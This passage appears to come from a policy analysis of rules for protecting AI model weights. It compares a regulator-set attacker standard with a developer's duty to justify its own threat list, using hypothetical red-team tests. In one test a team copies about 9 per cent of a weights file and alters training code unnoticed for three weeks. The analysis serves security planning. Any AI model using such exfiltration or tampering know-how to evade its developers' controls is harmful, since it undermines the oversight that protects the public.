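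In June a government team attacks the developer, working with an engineer who plays a recruited spy. The team reaches the two-terabyte file of weights and starts copying. The developer limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, and its staff stop the transfer after two days, when the team has about 9 per cent of the file. The regulator counts that as a pass. But the team has also changed some training code, which nobody notices for three weeks, so the developer fails on tampering. It must keep the model in a small isolated network until it passes a second test in September, and loses two months of full use.

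If a foreign state steals the weights in an OC5 operation, a developer whose defences met the OC4 standard must report the theft but owes no penalty. The government knowingly accepted this risk when it chose OC4.

Under a **duty to justify**, the developer submits its own list of attackers in April. It proposes to defend against OC3 operations and insiders. It argues that stopping states would achieve little, because a state could steal an equally good model from either of its rivals.

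No single company could check that claim, but the regulator has confidential reports from all three, which show that the rivals are about eight months behind. The regulator rejects the list in May. In June the developer promises to reach OC4 within a year and asks to use the model in the meantime, because it would lose its lead if it waited. The regulator agrees, and the model starts work in July as planned.

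If each year states have a 40 per cent chance of beating OC3 defences and a 10 per cent chance of beating OC4 defences, the developer's risk in that first year is about four times as high as under the first design. In exchange, the developer gets two extra months of full use. If an ordinary OC4 operation succeeds in November, the developer again owes no penalty, because the regulator approved the plan.

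The regulator could have avoided most of that extra risk by not letting the model start work until the defences were ready. The first design would also have gone much worse if officials had not begun to describe the attacker until January, when the forecast arrived. The developer would then have had six months to build defences that take years, and the regulator would have had to stop the model or waive the rule.
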